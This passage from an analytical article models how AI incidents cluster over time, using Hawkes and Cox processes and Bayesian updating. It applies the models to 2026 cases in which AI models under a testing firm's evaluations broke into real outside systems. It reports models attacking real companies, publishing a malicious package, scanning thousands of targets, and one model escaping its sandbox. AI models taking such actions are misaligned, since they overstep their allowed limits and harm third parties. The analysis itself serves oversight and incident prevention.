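$$f(\lambda)=\frac{\beta^r}{\Gamma(r)}\,\lambda^{r-1}e^{-\beta\lambda}$$

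The numbers *r* and $\beta$ set its shape and scale, and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions, with $\Gamma(n)=(n-1)!$ for whole numbers. Averaging the Poisson probability of *k* incidents over all the rates gives

$$P(k)=\int_0^\infty \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}f(\lambda)\,d\lambda=\frac{\beta^r}{k!\,\Gamma(r)}\int_0^\infty\lambda^{r+k-1}e^{-(1+\beta)\lambda}\,d\lambda$$

The last integral equals $\Gamma(r+k)/(1+\beta)^{r+k}$, so

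$$P(k)=\frac{\Gamma(r+k)}{k!\,\Gamma(r)}\left(\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\right)^{r}\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\right)^{k}$$

Suppose instead that all developers are alike. Each starts the year with incident rate *a*, and each incident raises that developer's rate by *c*, so a developer with *k* incidents so far has rate $a+ck$. Let $p_k(t)$ be the probability that a developer has had exactly *k* incidents by time *t*.

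1. A developer with no incidents has faced the constant rate *a* throughout, so $p_0(t)=e^{-at}$.
2. For larger *k*, the probability rises when a developer with $k-1$ incidents has another, and falls when a developer with *k* incidents has another: $p_k'=(a+c(k-1))\,p_{k-1}-(a+ck)\,p_k$.
3. For *k* = 1 the solution is $p_1(t)=\frac{a}{c}\,e^{-at}(1-e^{-ct})$. Each further incident multiplies the result by $\frac{a/c+k-1}{k}(1-e^{-ct})$.
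4. After one year, writing *r* for $a/c$,

$$p_k(1)=\frac{\Gamma(r+k)}{k!\,\Gamma(r)}\left(e^{-c}\right)^{r}\left(1-e^{-c}\right)^{k}$$

This is the first formula again, with $e^{-c}$ in place of $\beta/(1+\beta)$. For example, *r* = 1 and $\beta$ = 1 give the same counts as a starting rate of 0.69 that rises by 0.69 after each incident. Of 100 developers with an average of one incident a year, the expected numbers are:

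| Incidents in the year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different rates, no contagion | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Same starting rate, contagion | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Same rate, no contagion | 36.8 | 36.8 | 18.4 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

An analyst who knows the incident dates can partly distinguish contagion from constant rates that differ between developers. If the rates are constant, each developer's incidents fall at random times during the year. With contagion, incidents become more frequent as the year goes on, and about 59% of them fall in the second half.

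But growth produces the same acceleration. Suppose that there is no contagion, that developers' rates differ as before, and that every rate doubles over the year because usage doubles. A developer that has already had several incidents probably has a high rate. Given this and the growth, the expected rate for a developer with *k* incidents so far is 0.69 × (1 + *k*) at every moment of the year, exactly as with contagion. The two models therefore give the same probability to every set of dates, so no test of timing can distinguish them, however many developers it covers.

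### Self-exciting models

In the contagion model above, an incident raises the rate forever. A *Hawkes process*, also called a self-exciting process, is more realistic because each event raises the rate only temporarily. In a common version, the rate at time *t* is

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_0+\sum_{T_i<t}m\,e^{-\delta(t-T_i)}$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the rate of spontaneous events, the $T_i$ are the times of past events, $m$ is the jump after each one, and $\delta$ determines how fast the jump fades. With a base rate of 0.5 incidents a month, a jump of 1 and a $\delta$ of 2, the rate is 1.5 just after the first incident and 0.64 a month later if there are no further incidents.

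The total effect of one event is $n=m/\delta$, the average number of further events that it triggers directly. Those events trigger others, so if *n* is below 1, a spontaneous event leads on average to

$$1+n+n^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-n}$$

events, including itself. That is two events if *n* is 0.5 and five if it is 0.8. If *n* is above 1, the events can multiply without limit.

Correlated breaches are compatible with both contagion and a rate that varies at random. Bessy-Roland and two colleagues fitted Hawkes models, in which one event can trigger others, to public data breaches collected by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023) report in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* that these models captured both the clustering of breaches and the correlation between successive gaps. Awiszus and colleagues cite the Bessy-Roland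 study as a reason to use a Cox process, in which the rate itself varies at random and no event triggers another. Under a Cox process, a busy March makes a busy April more likely only because both months may share a high rate.

Boumezoued and colleagues also show by simulation that an outside cause can look like contagion. They simulated three days of cyberattacks in which each attack directly triggered 0.71 others on average, while newly published software vulnerabilities also raised the rate. They estimated *n* at 0.69 with a model that included the vulnerabilities, but at 1.04 with a model that used only the attack dates. A value of 1.04 would mean that attacks could multiply without limit. These estimates come from a single simulated record, and another would give somewhat different numbers. But the same thing happened with real attacks from the Hackmageddon database, where a better choice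 of vulnerability data nearly halved the estimated contagion.

Researchers can learn more about contagion if they know how it might spread. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui, 2026) treats ransomware like an epidemic, in which firms are susceptible, infected, or removed because they have recovered or secured their systems. The model includes a separate route for infection between subsidiaries of the same company. The equivalent for AI incidents would be a record of who had access to which method, and when.

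Public AI incident data are probably too sparse for a useful Hawkes model. From 2019, self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database never exceeded four a month. Abraham and colleagues found these counts too sparse to choose formally between hidden Markov models, which assume the incident rate switches among a few levels.

The data provide little evidence about contagion, as a rough calculation that isn't in their study shows. If the effect of an incident fades well within a month, the variance-to-mean ratio of monthly counts in a Hawkes process is about $1/(1-n)^2$. The observed ratio of 1.2 corresponds to an *n* of 0.09. But with 128 months of data, the ratio varies enough by chance to fit any *n* from 0, meaning no contagion, to almost 0.2. Growth could also account for some of the excess over 1.

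### What a rejection adds

Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% probability that incidents come in random order, 25% that a shared cause makes them cluster, and 25% that contagion does. The test rejects randomness in 5% of random records. Assume it would also reject randomness in 60% of records with a shared cause and 66% of records with contagion, and that it rejects randomness in the analyst's record.

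| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of rejection | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 5% | 0.025 | 7% |
| Shared cause | 25% | 60% | 0.150 | 44% |
| Contagion | 25% | 66% | 0.165 | 49% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.34. The rejection counts strongly against chance, but contagion and a shared cause are still almost equally likely. Their odds have moved from 1:1 to 1.1:1. Even if the test rejected randomness in ten independent records, the odds would move only to about 2.6:1.

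Suppose the analyst then learns that all the incidents happened in tests by the same outside firm. If this is 90% likely with a shared cause and 20% likely otherwise, the probability of a shared cause rises from 44% to 78%, while contagion falls to 19% and chance to 3%. Knowing which firm ran the tests helps distinguish a shared cause from contagion far more than ten runs tests would.

### Evidence beyond the run count

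The explanations make different predictions about other kinds of evidence.

| Explanation | Clustering on occurrence dates | Clustering in mandatory records | Same periods at several developers | Clustering around releases | Common supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Not in new data | Not in new data | Only by coincidence | Only by coincidence | Only by coincidence |
| Changing rate at one developer | Yes | Yes | No | Often | No |
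| Shared cause | Yes, if it is temporary | Yes, if it is temporary | Yes | If it involves releases or the tests before them | Often |
| Contagion | Yes | Yes | Often, with a lag | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Reporting effects | No | No | Often | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

Most of these tendencies have exceptions. Growth in AI use can raise the incident rate at many developers at once, so it may look like a shared cause. Reporting effects can change the pattern of occurrence dates if investigators search only a few months of logs. A mandatory record helps only if the rules stay the same and companies comply. Where such a record exists, as it does for self-driving cars in California, comparing it with press reports can show that the two follow different trends.

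Contagion also requires some way for the earlier incident to have influenced the later one. Attackers can only copy a method they know about. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, can't have inspired the cases that happened before it.

A new model release can change the incident rate even when the model's surroundings stay the same. Anthropic recreated part of one of its break-ins as a simulated test, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. If incidents fell after a developer switched models and nothing else changed, the new model would be the most likely reason.

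### Irregular and the open connection

The clearest shared cause in the 2026 cases is a startup called Irregular, which tests models for dangerous hacking skills before their release. Its tests account for the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, the website break-in that OpenAI described on August 4, and the cases at Meta and Google. Anthropic's fourth case, from January, also occurred in an Irregular test.

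Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, points out that the Hugging Face break-in and the UK institute's cases are separate. The Associated Press timeline mentions no link to Irregular for any of the cases that became public after Google's.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models were told they had no internet access when they did. In one test, Irregular had invented a company whose name happened to match a real web domain, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. OpenAI also reported a break-in at a real site that shared its name with a fictional target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the name problem affected several customers.

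Irregular and its customers describe the shared cause slightly differently. Irregular says the disclosures after July 30 were "not materially separate incidents" and that the issue came from a single test scenario. But Anthropic's first three incidents involved three different scenarios. In the second, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and in the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one. The open internet connection is a more likely common cause than any one scenario.

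Irregular and Anthropic also differ on how much the models contributed. Irregular doesn't think the name problem revealed anything notable about a particular model. In July, Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to behave as intended). It revised this view in September, after finding that its models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The internet connection made the break-ins possible, but the models' behaviour also contributed.

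An analyst still has to decide whether to count cases with the same cause as one incident. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) puts the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases in a single entry, while a calendar for each developer would count them separately. If all the Irregular cases count as one incident, disclosed on July 30, then in the twelve-week record of disclosures from July to October the p-value for the AP list stays at 0.015, but the p-value for the fuller list rises from 0.055 to 0.28. How often models break into outside systems is a separate question, and an analyst studying it should count every break-in, since each one harmed or endangered somebody.

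Incidents with a shared cause need not occur at about the same time. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, places the incidents in May, but that fits only some of them. Anthropic's dates go back to April for the first three cases and January for the fourth. The problem therefore lasted at least four months, and a model could encounter it only while Irregular was testing that model.

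Those tests come in short bursts. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours before a release to run at least thousands of simulations, and it says incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If a round had 5,000 simulations and the rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident would be 39%, compared with zero between rounds. Incidents would therefore tend to happen shortly before releases, and developers with similar release dates could have them in the same weeks without influencing one another.

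The disclosure dates were no better a guide to the cause. According to Constantin, Irregular told the affected developers in late July, but the public learned of the four companies' cases over about seven weeks. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google believed it didn't have to disclose its case. On August 7, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the problem had affected other clients. A calendar of disclosures would spread this one problem over July, August and September. A search of Anthropic's test logs identified the supplier.

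Some shared causes don't involve a supplier. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* blamed preventable weaknesses in test environments for both the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran capable models with reduced safeguards and relied on the environment to contain them. OpenAI's model escaped through an unknown software flaw it found, whereas in Anthropic's cases the connection was already open. Closing Irregular's connection would have prevented only Anthropic's cases.

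### When there is no clustering

A high p-value does not rule out most of these explanations. The test often misses moderate clustering in short records, and some causes produce no clusters even in a perfect record.

A permanent fault can cause incidents without making them cluster. If Irregular had tested models at a steady pace in an environment that was always open to the internet, incidents would have occurred at a constant rate. A runs test would have found nothing unusual, even though every incident had the same cause.

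Very fast contagion can also go undetected. Suppose each incident directly triggers half an incident on average, and each chain of incidents ends within a few days. Half of all incidents then result from earlier ones. But in a monthly sequence, an incident and those it triggers will usually fall in the same month and count as a single 1. The months are almost independent, so the test will rarely reject independence. Weekly or daily sequences, or monthly incident counts, might reveal the pattern.

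The result also doesn't measure how dangerous a developer's systems are. If a developer has a 50% chance of an incident every month, independent of other months, its sequence is random, but it averages six months with incidents a year.

If the record uses occurrence dates and is long enough, a lack of clustering is evidence against bad spells that last for many periods. It would count against a claim, for instance, that a new model caused half a year of unusually frequent incidents. A lack of clustering in disclosure dates is much weaker evidence, because reporting delays can hide real clusters.

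### Fixes, warnings and records

These distinctions matter because the right response depends on the cause.

If several developers share a faulty supplier, one repair can protect all of them. Irregular disabled the affected test, and OpenAI reports that the firm also paused its evaluations and added safeguards to the test environment. But the developers still depend on Irregular. Omer Nevo, one of its founders, told Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that the firm had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. Another mistake there could affect several developers, so they would benefit from common rules on internet access during tests. Irregular has promised a white paper on the subject.

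Fast warnings are important if incidents trigger other incidents. In a Hawkes process with an *n* of 0.8, each spontaneous incident results in five incidents on average, including itself. If warnings prevent half of the incidents that each one would otherwise trigger, *n* falls to 0.4 and the average falls to 1.7. Preventing half of the spontaneous incidents would reduce the total by only half. If there is no contagion, there are no copied incidents for warnings to prevent, but warnings can still help others find a shared fault.

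This happened in July, when Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. The public disclosures took much longer. Irregular plans to share information even faster, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. The firm also wants rules for sharing test transcripts in place before the next incident. Without them, developers may have to negotiate over confidential material while a fault is still active.

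If the clustering comes from reporting, repairs and warnings will not remove it. Developers would need to publish cases under a fixed rule instead of deciding one by one or waiting for a journalist. Under a rule requiring publication within two weeks, Google's case would have become public by mid-August instead of September 18. Each entry should also state when the incident happened, when the developer learned of it, and which supplier and model were involved. An analyst could then check for a common supplier directly instead of inferring one from the dates.
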